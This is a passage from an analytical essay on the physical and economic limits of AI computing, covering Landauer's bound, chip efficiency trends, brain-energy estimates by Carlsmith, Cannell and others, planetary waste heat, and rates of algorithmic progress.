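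Jonathan Koomey, for whom the historical efficiency trend is named, has also found that growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed. In *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), transistor counts for central processors up to 2025 fall increasingly behind a doubling every two years. Transistor counts don't measure energy, but the 2020 forecast relied on transistors continuing to shrink. Koomey still sees opportunities in smaller switches and in better software and chip design.

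Such forecasts depend more on how much improvement they assume is left than on the exact trend. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement takes 21 years, and the 2.5×10⁸-fold improvement that would bring an H100 to one erasure per FLOP takes 75. Conventional chips would probably reach their own ceiling decades before then, and further progress would need a different technology, so the 75-year figure is not a realistic prediction.

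Other commenters pointed out that improving energy efficiency is not the only way to get more from computers. One objected that new algorithms had been improving AI all along, and a reply cited an OpenAI study that found training an image classifier had become 44 times as efficient in seven years. A limit on FLOP per joule also doesn't limit the total energy available, and another commenter estimated that the sunlight falling on the United States carries at least 10,000 times as much power as the country's computers use.

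### The electricity for one training run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP shows what these distances mean in practice. It is about ten times the computation that Ho and colleagues attribute to training GPT-4. The costs below assume 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US industrial price in their paper:

| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Electricity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at peak efficiency, FP16 | 1.4×10¹² | 20 GWh | $2 million |
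| Estimated CMOS ceiling, FP16 | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 96 MWh | $9,600 |
| Landauer's bound, 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 3.5×10¹⁷ | 80 kWh | $8 |
| Landauer's bound, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.5×10¹⁹ | 0.8 kWh | 8 cents |

At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the minimum energy for the whole run is about what a large electric car's battery stores. Real runs use more than the 20 GWh in the top row because processors seldom run at peak speed and cooling also needs power.

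However, electricity is a small part of the cost. The run would occupy about 3,200 H100s for a year. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its useful life at about five years, so a year's use of the chips would cost $19 million, compared with $2 million for electricity. A chip at the CMOS ceiling would save nearly all of the $2 million, but if it cost as much per FLOP as an H100, the total would fall by less than a tenth. Electricity is also a small share in the 2020 post, where hippke estimates the market price of training GPT-3 at $5 million and the electricity at $350,000, or 7%.

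Energy would become the main expense only if hardware became much cheaper while electricity did not, a possibility Ho and colleagues raise. In that case, their efficiency ceiling would limit how many operations a fixed budget could buy. They also calculate that a training run using the world's entire energy supply for a year, about 5×10²⁰ joules, could perform at most about 10³⁵ FLOP on conventional chips at the estimated FP16 ceiling.

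### Single memory bits near the bound

Some laboratory devices already work within a factor of ten of Landauer's bound, which can suggest that computers soon will too. One such device is the superconducting bit in Amir's news report, which Fridman, Keren and colleagues describe in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026). They made the bit and studied a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, in a strip of niobium at 4.2 K. Flaws in the metal hold a vortex in place, and where two flaws lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex has two resting positions that could represent 0 and 1.

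They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor on a fine tip. The heat was too small to measure directly, so they calculated the work from the force and from how far the vortex lagged behind it. For one pair of positions, a full cycle took as little work as four times kT ln 2. At low frequencies it took less than kT ln 2, but the vortex then had time to hop between the two positions at random, so it was not storing information.

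The experiment by Fridman and colleagues used a continuous back-and-forth motion instead of erasing a bit. The motion starts each push from a known position and crosses the barrier twice per cycle, while an erasure starts from a random position and has to cross only half the time. They estimated the energy of a real erasure by simulating one with values fitted to the experiment. The simulated erasure used about five times kT ln 2 at 150 kilohertz. They expect about ten times kT ln 2 at 250 megahertz, which is the highest speed they think possible and a seventh of the H100's clock speed.

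The pair of positions behind these estimates would also make a poor memory. Without a push, the vortex hopped between them about 7,000 times a second, so a stored bit would last roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Fridman and colleagues calculate that a vortex in another pair of positions in the same strip would stay in place for days, but moving it took more work.

A magnetic experiment came closer to the bound at room temperature. In *Quantum Landauer Erasure using magnetic tunneling junctions*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested arrays of about 100,000 junctions, each of which stores a bit in the magnetic direction of a thin layer. Coils weakened the barrier between the two directions, then pushed the magnets towards one of them. From the magnets' response to the field, the researchers calculated an average loss of (4.1 ± 2.0) × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

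They report this as 1.0 times kT ln 2, but it is 1.4 times that, so they seem to have left out the ln 2. The uncertainty range includes values below the bound. The calculated loss also covers only the magnets, not the electricity the coils used. Wang and colleagues' simulations came near the bound when the field changed by less than 10 millitesla per second. Removing the barrier takes about 80 millitesla, so that stage alone would last at least eight seconds, or 15 billion clock cycles of an H100.

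Earlier nanomagnet experiments had the same limitation. In Physics World's *Nanomagnet memories approach low power limit*, researcher Jeffrey Bokor hoped for materials that a voltage could switch directly, without an external magnetic field. Heat and stray fields also easily disturb such low-power devices, according to the article.

In a computer built like today's, a memory cell that used no energy would save only 0.2% of the energy of a read, according to figures from Ho and colleagues, because most of that energy goes into the wires. A processor's bits must also control other bits, which neither experiment tested, and both experiments relied on laboratory instruments to read the result. The 2012 glass bead experiment had already reached the bound, but it did not bring computers closer to it.

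News headlines can extend a result about a memory cell to a whole data centre. TechRadar's *Scientists say ‘ultrafast magnetic-field pulses’ could help AI data centers cut their energy usage by 100x* (2026) describes work on carefully shaped magnetic pulses and adds that the method could approach thermodynamic limits. For that work, physicists at the University of Edinburgh simulated the switching of thin magnetic materials. According to InternetUA's *Науковці розробили метод запису даних у пам’ять* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, one switch took 0.94 to 9.7 nanojoules in the simulations, compared with 43 to 91 for ordinary pulses. The lowest figure is 3×10¹¹ times Landauer's bound, and is enough energy for 1,300 FP16 operations on an H100. The researchers think better materials and smaller devices could in theory bring the energy down to femtojoules, but even one femtojoule is 350,000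 times the bound.

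## Ceilings argued from the energy use of the human brain

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of the power of an H100. Some writers on AI therefore start from the brain's energy use instead of a chip's to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, how far hardware can improve beyond that level, and whether AI could ever surpass people.

### Carlsmith's limit method

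Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He put most weight on a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he estimated that each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

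Carlsmith also wanted an upper bound that depended less on how the brain works. In the full report, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he calls his approach the limit method. At the brain's temperature of 310 K, kT ln 2 is 2.97×10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (2.97×10⁻²¹) ≈ 7×10²¹ bits per second.

Most estimates of the brain's power use are between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of that power goes to tasks other than signalling. Using the full 20 watts therefore overestimates the power used for signalling, which is acceptable in an upper bound.

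Converting erasures to FLOP requires two more assumptions. The first is that each basic operation that matters to the brain's performance erases at least one bit. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. If both hold on average, a computer needs no more than 7×10²¹ FLOP per second to match the brain. The argument does not depend on how many bits the computer itself erases.

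Thermodynamics supports neither assumption, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs when each brick takes a pound of mortar and an older bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough, but if it is made of steel, its mortar is little help in estimating how many bricks would replace it. Similarly, the brain could do a lot of useful work with few erasures.

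Carlsmith also gives lower figures, which assume that the brain's operations resemble a computer's. Counting 8 erasures for each 8-bit FLOP gives 9×10²⁰ FLOP per second, and counting 512, an estimate for current digital multipliers, gives about 10¹⁹. These figures are less reliable as upper bounds, because assuming more erasures per FLOP lowers the result without any new evidence about what the brain does.

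### What the experts said

Carlsmith discussed the argument with several physicists and computer scientists. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, called it "a very reasonable loose upper bound" but expected the true figure to be many orders of magnitude lower. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He also expected computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it.

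Jess Riedel, another physicist, told Open Philanthropy that he was very convinced by the limit on erasures. He also accepted the step to FLOP, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He expected many erasures partly because the brain has to reduce a huge amount of sensory data to simple decisions. When a rock flies towards someone's head, for example, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain must decide whether to dodge left or right. This shows that the brain discards most of its input, but not that every intermediate step erases a bit, because a machine that uncomputes its intermediate results could reach the same decision and erase only the input.

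According to Open Philanthropy's notes, David Wolpert considered the calculation a legitimate first rough estimate of the brain's erasures but said a rigorous version would take a large research project. The bound applies to the fall in entropy during each step of a computation, but the brain continually receives new input and runs many computations at once, while its total entropy hardly changes. Wolpert thought the simple calculation would suit an idealized brain that did one computation at a time. He added that cells' protein-building machinery comes within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's bound, but he expected neurons to be much less efficient.

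Michael Frank also accepted the limit on erasures. But he told Open Philanthropy he was reluctant to infer the computing power needed to match the brain, because researchers know too little about which of its processes matter for thinking. He thought some of these processes might be nearly reversible, but guessed this would make little difference to the computing power needed for a simulation.

The clearest objection appears in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020). Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the energy needed for erasure cannot by itself limit the FLOP required, because good enough hardware could perform very complex computations with almost no erasures. If proteins could multiply a list of numbers by a large table of adjustable weights in one step, while dissipating almost no energy, Landauer's bound would require only that the multiplication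 be reversible. He thought reversible multiplications would be just as useful for neural networks.

Christiano preferred a bound based on the brain's chemistry. The brain gets its energy from ATP molecules, which each release about 25 kT, so 20 watts corresponds to about 2×10²⁰ molecules per second. He was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 of them for the equivalent of one FLOP, which limits the compute needed to match the brain to 2×10¹⁹ FLOP per second. This bound is over 300 times lower than 7×10²¹, but it rests on a judgement about biology and does not use Landauer's bound.

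Carlsmith came to a similar view. He found the evidence about the brain's hardware more convincing than general arguments about algorithms. A single spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends, dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, so the brain shows no sign of being nearly reversible. But this kind of argument compares energy directly with FLOP, and he saw no special reason for it to use 0.69 kT as the dividing line. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he put the probability that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second below 10%.

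Quoting 7×10²¹ as an estimate of what the brain computes would be a mistake, since the figure is seven million times the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Using it as a limit on machines would also be a mistake, because a computer can draw more than 20 watts. At the peak rate Microsoft gives for its Maia 200, 700,000 of these chips would perform 7×10²¹ FP4 operations per second on about 525 megawatts.

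### Cannell's synapse estimate

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits on efficiency. Cannell had argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limits for its size.

His estimate treats the brain's wiring and its synapses separately. The model of wire losses described earlier gives 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring. For the synapses, he assumes that each signal involves roughly one multiplication, of the incoming signal's strength by the connection's strength. The synapse represents the result by the number of ions (charged atoms) that cross the receiving cell's membrane.

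That number varies by chance, so a precise result needs many ions. Cannell calculates the precision as the base-2 logarithm of the number of charge carriers, minus the entropy of the noise in bits. He assumes an error probability of 0.06 per carrier, which means b bits of precision need about 4ᵇ carriers. For 8 bits this is 65,536, which he rounds to about 100,000.

At 0.1 eV per carrier, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,500 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, the brain's synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt. Adding the wiring gives 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual use at 10 watts, 5 to 50 times as much. He also points out that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane during a typical signal, and takes this as support for his model.

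The result depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at around 5 bits, which would take only 4⁵ = 1,024 carriers and 1/64 of the energy. He acknowledges that most synapses are well below 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones dominate the average energy because energy rises steeply with precision. His conclusion therefore holds only if a substantial share of the brain's synapses work at about 8 bits and need that precision.

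### Objections to the synapse estimate

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objected that physics doesn't require multiplication to be done with an analogue device. Erasing both inputs of a digital 8-bit multiplication takes 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

This objection is good against a claim about thermodynamics but weaker against one about ordinary chips. If each of the 320 gates in the 8-bit multiplier described earlier lost 1 eV, a multiplication would take 320 eV. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplication, which would take 3,000 eV at the same loss per transistor, before counting wires. Cannell's analogue figure is therefore within about an order of magnitude of the digital figure for conventional hardware.

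According to Cannell's comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Yudkowsky argued that the brain is inefficient because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre. He estimated that it uses half a million times more energy than Landauer's limit. Cannell replied that signals in conventional wires inevitably dissipate energy along their length, and that Yudkowsky's figure makes sense only if the brain is compared with exotic reversible machines.

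The two estimates differ so much largely because they assume the brain performs different tasks, and its energy use does not determine which one it performs. If a spike dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT and reaches 10,000 synapses, it uses 1 to 10 million kT per synapse. If each synapse performs Cannell's 8-bit multiplication, for which his minimum is about 240,000 kT, the brain uses only 4 to 40 times the minimum. If the spike instead delivers one bit to each synapse, and energy is needed only to erase that bit afterwards, the minimum is 0.69 kT and the brain uses 1.4 to 14 million times as much.

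DaemonicSigil also criticised the word "thermodynamic", because Cannell's argument depends on the difficulty of building optical or superconducting links. Cannell replied, as in the dispute over reliable erasure, that he meant only conventional computers, which for him include the brain. His conclusion is therefore a forecast about engineering, and new kinds of hardware could overturn it.

A commenter quoted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* contrasted Cannell's approach with Carlsmith's. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP would be enough to model the brain's mechanisms, while Cannell tries to compare how much computation brains and chips perform, which requires a common unit for two very different kinds of machine.

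### From brain efficiency to the speed of AI progress

Cannell thought the brain's efficiency mattered because it affects how fast AI could improve after reaching human level. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, hardware could still improve a millionfold after matching it. AI systems that designed better hardware might make that progress quickly, which writers on AI call a hard takeoff. If the brain is already close to the limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, and progress beyond human level should be slower.

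This inference assumes that AI will match the brain's abilities and its energy efficiency at the same time. *Brain Efficiency* itself describes a scenario in which AI matches the abilities first. Cannell wrote that, with the right software, about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 human-level agents, each using about 1 kilowatt. That is 100 times the brain's power, so hardware could still become 100 times more energy-efficient after AI reached human level, even if the brain's efficiency were the exact limit.

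Energy at this level would also be cheap. One kilowatt for a year costs about $900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argued that the electricity bill would not be an obstacle for an AI server that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Such a server would use about 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $17,500 a year, less than many salaries. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell agreed that an energy disadvantage of 100 or 1,000 times would not be a serious problem, though a billionfold one would.

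Another commenter there compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories. Planes can use more energy per mile and still be more useful, because their fuel is cheap and they are faster. The brain also had to run on the food available to early humans and be small enough to pass through the birth canal, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. Even if no machine could do more operations per joule than the brain, a machine with a thousand times the power could do a thousand times as many operations per second at the same efficiency.

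Cannell also argued that size and heat limit how fast machines can be. He calculated that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its radius at the same power would reach about 1,180 K. But his formula assumes that heat escapes only by radiation. As commenters pointed out, blood carries heat away from the brain, and air or liquid carries it away from chips, so the calculation doesn't give the temperature of a real machine. Cannell is still right that smaller devices are harder to cool, and he doubted that better cooling would give large gains.

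In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, he defended his conclusion by saying he was arguing against a narrower scenario, in which an AI on existing hardware rewrites its own code and soon becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient. He compared this to showing that a planned nuclear test won't ignite the atmosphere, which doesn't require proving that no future technology could. He added that making more processors takes time and that training GPT-4 had already used a noticeable share of Nvidia's output.

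Commenters replied that an AI that rewrites its code improves its algorithms, not the thermodynamic efficiency of its hardware. The brain's distance from a physical limit is therefore weak evidence about this scenario. It is better evidence about how much more efficient conventional chips can become, if Cannell's figures for synapses and wires are right.

### Stiefel and Coggan's energy equation

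Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. According to Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the "basic thermodynamics of computation" makes a takeover by superintelligent AI highly unlikely any time soon. They calculate the power that such an AI would need from what they call the Erasi equation:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

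| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E(brain) | Power of one human brain | 12 W |
| f | How many times more energy computers need than brains | 2.7×10¹³ |
| G | Number of people the AI must match | 1 or 8 billion |
| s | How far it must surpass them | 3 |

The value s = 3 is based on a chimpanzee's brain being about a third the size of a human's. The AI would need 9.7×10¹⁴ watts (about 800 times US generating capacity) to surpass one person and 7.8×10²⁴ watts (about 2% of the Sun's output) to surpass all of humanity.

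Neither the equation nor the calculation of f uses Landauer's bound. The value of f comes from a computer simulation of brain tissue. The Swiss Blue Brain Project simulated 10 million neurons in great biological detail, using 270 kilowatts. Simulating one second of activity took more than 8 hours, about 30,000 times slower than real life. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to 2.7 megawatts for a mouse brain with 100 million neurons, and then to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain with 1,000 times as many.

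They then say that the brain is 9×10⁸ times more efficient than the simulation. But 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25×10⁸, so their figure is four times too high. They multiply it by 30,000 to correct for the simulation's slow speed, which gives the 2.7×10¹³ in the equation. With the correct ratio, f is 6.75×10¹², and surpassing one person takes 2.4×10¹⁴ watts.

The corrected calculation also shows that the brain's efficiency has no effect on the answer. The equation multiplies by 12 watts, but f already includes a division by 12 watts, so the two cancel. This leaves 2.7 gigawatts × 30,000 × 3, the power of one simulation scaled up to a larger brain, a higher speed and a threefold advantage.

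Landauer's bound would permit a far more efficient simulation. At the stated speed of 1,460 trillion FLOP per second for 8 hours, each simulated second of the 10-million-neuron circuit takes about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. A human brain at the same level of detail would take 4×10²³ FLOP per second. Even if each FLOP required 1,000 erasures, the minimum power under Landauer's bound would be 1.2×10⁶ watts, nearly 70 million times less than the 8.1×10¹³ watts that the corrected calculation gives for one brain. Most of the power in the equation therefore reflects the particular hardware used for the simulation.

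### Why AI need not simulate a brain

The scaled-up simulation needs about 60 times as many FLOP per second as Carlsmith's loose upper bound, and 400 million times as many as he thinks is probably enough, because it reproduces biological details that may have little to do with solving problems. A count based on such a detailed simulation fails a test that Christiano proposed in his discussions with Open Philanthropy. Under this test, a counting method applied to a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second should give 10¹⁴, not the much larger number needed to simulate every transistor in it.

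Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must perform the same amount of computation, just as an ox and a car do the same work when they pull a cart a given distance. Unlike that work, the operations and energy needed to compute the same answer depend on the method and the machine.

They accept that leaving out biological detail might reduce the energy 1,000-fold, but say this would not solve the problem. By their own figures, it would reduce the power needed to surpass one person to 9.7×10¹¹ watts, below the US generating capacity of 1.2×10¹² watts. Correcting the arithmetic error lowers the requirement to 2.4×10¹¹ watts. Both amounts are still enormous, but they do not support the claim that the requirement is orders of magnitude above a large nation's supply under any reasonable assumptions.

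If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match a human brain, a single H100 running at its peak rate could supply that compute on 700 watts. It would still need enough memory, fast enough access to that memory, and software that perhaps nobody knows how to write. The equation gives 3.2×10¹⁴ watts for matching the same brain, which shows how much the result depends on the assumed number of FLOP.

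AI systems in 2026 write substantial programs and prove new mathematical theorems without simulating biological neurons. They run on processors such as the Maia 200, which uses up to 750 watts. The 9.7×10¹⁴ watts in the equation would power 1.3 trillion of these chips and is about 50 times humanity's total energy supply. Stiefel and Coggan might not accept these AI systems as counterexamples, because they treat intelligence as equivalent only when the computation is equally complex. But that definition assumes that equivalent intelligence requires brain-like amounts of computing. A forecast about a takeover depends on whether a machine needs that much computing to outperform people, and the definition gives no reason to think it does.

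Their narrower conclusion is more defensible. A detailed simulation of a whole human brain on the hardware they studied would indeed take an impractical amount of energy. They consider superintelligence possible in principle and say new technology could remove the obstacle.

### Sandberg's comparison of brains and computers

The physicist Lawrence Krauss similarly claimed that a computer with the abilities of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the brain's power. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg calculated that, at an average of 25 nanojoules per operation, 10 terawatts would power 4×10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. He warned that you can get "any answer you want" by assuming a number of operations for the brain and then calculating their energy.

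Sandberg also applied Landauer's bound to the brain. He took the minimum energy per operation at body temperature as 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules and found that 20 watts allows 1.6×10²² irreversible operations per second. The correct minimum, kT ln 2, is 2.97×10⁻²¹ joules. His figure equals kT log₁₀ 2, so he probably used the wrong logarithm. The correct minimum gives 7×10²¹ operations per second, as Carlsmith found. The two results differ by a factor of 2.3, which hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude argument.

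Sandberg then compared this limit with two ways of measuring what the brain does. A standard model of the electrical currents in a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second. If every synapse needed its own copy of the model, his figures would allow only about 17 erasures per FLOP, or 7 with the correct minimum. He concluded that synapses are fairly efficient, but noted that a simpler model, which needs 13 FLOP per time step instead of 1,200, may reproduce the right behaviour.

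His other measure uses a study that found a simple network model loses about one bit per spike. With 100 billion neurons each firing about once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, and Landauer's bound would require only 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts. But the study measured how quickly small uncertainties about the network's state grow, while Landauer's bound concerns different states that become indistinguishable, so equating the two is a further assumption.

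The next table applies these measures, and two from earlier in this section, to a 20-watt brain at 310 K:

| What counts as the brain's work | Amount per second | Energy per bit or FLOP, as a multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit lost per spike | 10¹¹ bits | 7×10¹⁰ |
| The computing power Carlsmith thinks is probably enough | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7×10⁶ |
| A detailed electrical model of every synapse | 10²¹ FLOP | 7 |
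| The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up | 4×10²³ FLOP | 0.016 |

The brain's energy use appears to be anywhere from eleven orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound to 60 times below it. The brain doesn't perform the FLOP that a computer would need to simulate it, so the last figure doesn't mean that the brain violates thermodynamics, and the 7 in the row above isn't evidence that synapses are close to a physical limit.

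Sandberg concluded that the brain's energy use proves only that a system this efficient can exist. A machine might do the same mental tasks with far less computation, and he thought nobody could calculate the minimum without first understanding intelligence. His example was sorting a list of 1,000 items, which takes a person about an hour. At 20 watts, the brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A computer needs about 10,000 comparisons. Even at ten operations per comparison and Sandberg's figure of 25 nanojoules per operation, it uses 0.0025 joules, about 30 million times less than the brain.

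## From operations per joule to limits on intelligence

Even a correct ceiling on FLOP per joule doesn't by itself limit what AI can do. That limit also depends on how many joules will be available and how much a system can achieve with each FLOP, and Landauer's bound determines neither.

### How much energy there could be

At any given efficiency, twice the energy allows twice the FLOP. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate the room for growth in energy separately from their hardware ceiling. In early 2025 they estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and thought this share could rise about 100-fold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which they count as about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add about 9 more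 orders of magnitude.

The factor of 3,000 is extreme. The world's energy supply is about 5×10²⁰ joules a year, or 1.6×10¹³ watts. If the factor applies to that whole supply, it implies 4.8×10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Present solar panels convert about 20–25% of sunlight into electricity, so they couldn't supply this much even if they covered the planet under cloudless skies.

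### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that computers use becomes heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that heat dissipation will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. They note that solar and wind power redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat.

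The distinction is sound for modest amounts of power. At 4.8×10¹⁶ watts, however, nuclear power would add 93 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, and this imbalance warms the climate. Solar power on that scale could also cause warming, because panels are darker than most ground. If they made the planet absorb an extra 1% of incoming sunlight, they would add 3.4 watts per square metre.

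Heat could therefore limit computing on Earth long before the energy runs out. But the limit depends on how much warming people will accept, so physics alone can't determine it. Allowing an extra 0.1 watts per square metre, for example, would permit new heat equal to about three times the world's current energy supply.

Zhu and Zhu cite Landauer's bound to show that computing must produce heat, but conservation of energy is enough to show this. A data centre that draws a gigawatt releases about a gigawatt of heat, and would do so even if erasing a bit released none. Zhu and Zhu also call waste heat "strictly proportional to the scale and speed of the computation". That holds only while FLOP per joule stays constant, and in recent AI chips it has doubled about every three years.

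*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) attaches a deadline to the argument. Zhu and Zhu take 0.3 °C as the warming left before the Earth reaches a critical threshold of 1.5 °C, and multiply it by an estimate of the Earth's effective heat capacity:

0.3 °C × 4.76×10²³ joules per °C ≈ 1.42×10²³ joules.

The present imbalance adds 2.19×10²² joules a year, so the Earth would reach the threshold in about 6.5 years. This calculation includes neither Landauer's bound nor the energy use of AI. The paper quotes the bound and says that logic gates typically release 10⁵ times as much heat, but the estimate would be the same if gates already operated at the bound.

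Zhu and Zhu describe the yearly 2.19×10²² joules as "un-emitted waste heat". Most of it is energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. The heat from humanity's entire energy supply equals 2.3% of that total. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor" but don't give a figure. If AI used 0.3% of all energy, not just of electricity, its heat would equal 0.007% of the total.

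They also describe a scenario in which unrestrained AI growth shortens the 6.5 years to 4 or 5. To shorten that time to 5 years through waste heat, AI would have to release an average of 6.5×10²¹ joules a year, starting now, which is 13 times the world's present energy supply.

The paper is also wrong to call quantum computing on Earth "thermally futile" on the grounds that the machines operate at about 0.015 K. An ideal refrigerator would need about 20,000 joules of work per joule of heat removed, but the minimum heat per erased bit is lower by the same factor, as in any refrigerated computer. Whether a quantum computer saves energy depends on how much heat the real machine releases and how many operations it needs for the task.

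Moving computers into space would keep their heat away from the Earth, but Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator. A surface at 300 K radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so a flat radiator that emits from both sides needs about 1.1 square kilometres per gigawatt. Using the cold of deep space to erase more bits per joule requires a much larger radiator as well as efficient chips, because radiated power falls with the fourth power of temperature. At 30 K, a joule could erase ten times as many bits as at 300 K, but the radiator would have to be 10,000 times larger for the same power.

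### How much a FLOP can do

A limit on FLOP would limit capability only if capability per FLOP had a maximum, and so far capability per FLOP has kept rising. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three times as many training FLOP as the new one to reach a given level of performance, the new method has a gain of 3.

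Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of progress from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests. They first placed all the models and tests on a single scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the FLOP used to train it, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models of the same generation share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

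exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year.

By comparison, hardware that doubles its efficiency every 2.7 years takes seven years to gain a factor of six.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. The first two LLaMA generations give about 5 and 4, while the third gives 20, which the group distrusts but has no strong reason to exclude. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and includes improvements made after the first stage of training. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023, which focused on that first stage, was about threefold a year.

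Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also points to rapid progress. Its chief science officer is now Jared Kaplan, the physicist who discussed the brain's limits with Open Philanthropy in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A later clarification confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

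### Compute and algorithms are not independent

Davidson and colleagues add up the orders of magnitude they expect from each source. Software contributes 12, chips 6 and energy on Earth 5. The total is 23, or about 32 with all the Sun's output. Adding them assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

Some important algorithms don't behave like this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* reports that most of the innovations tested give the same benefit at any scale, but together improve efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Two others account for 91% of the total gain at 2×10²³ FLOP: the transformer, which is the network design behind present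 language models, and a better division of training compute between model size and data. Both help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how an algorithm's savings can grow with scale. A technique might save only a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. He concludes that this weakens the case for an explosive improvement through software alone, though probably only slightly, given how he thinks AI companies measure their progress. If savings grow with scale, a limit on FLOP could also reduce the gains available from software. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms too, because they have to test them. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

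The result also depends on how an author measures capability. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k = 0.168, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 points. The 6.5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues find between present chips and their hardware ceiling would add 2.5 points, or 2.4 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

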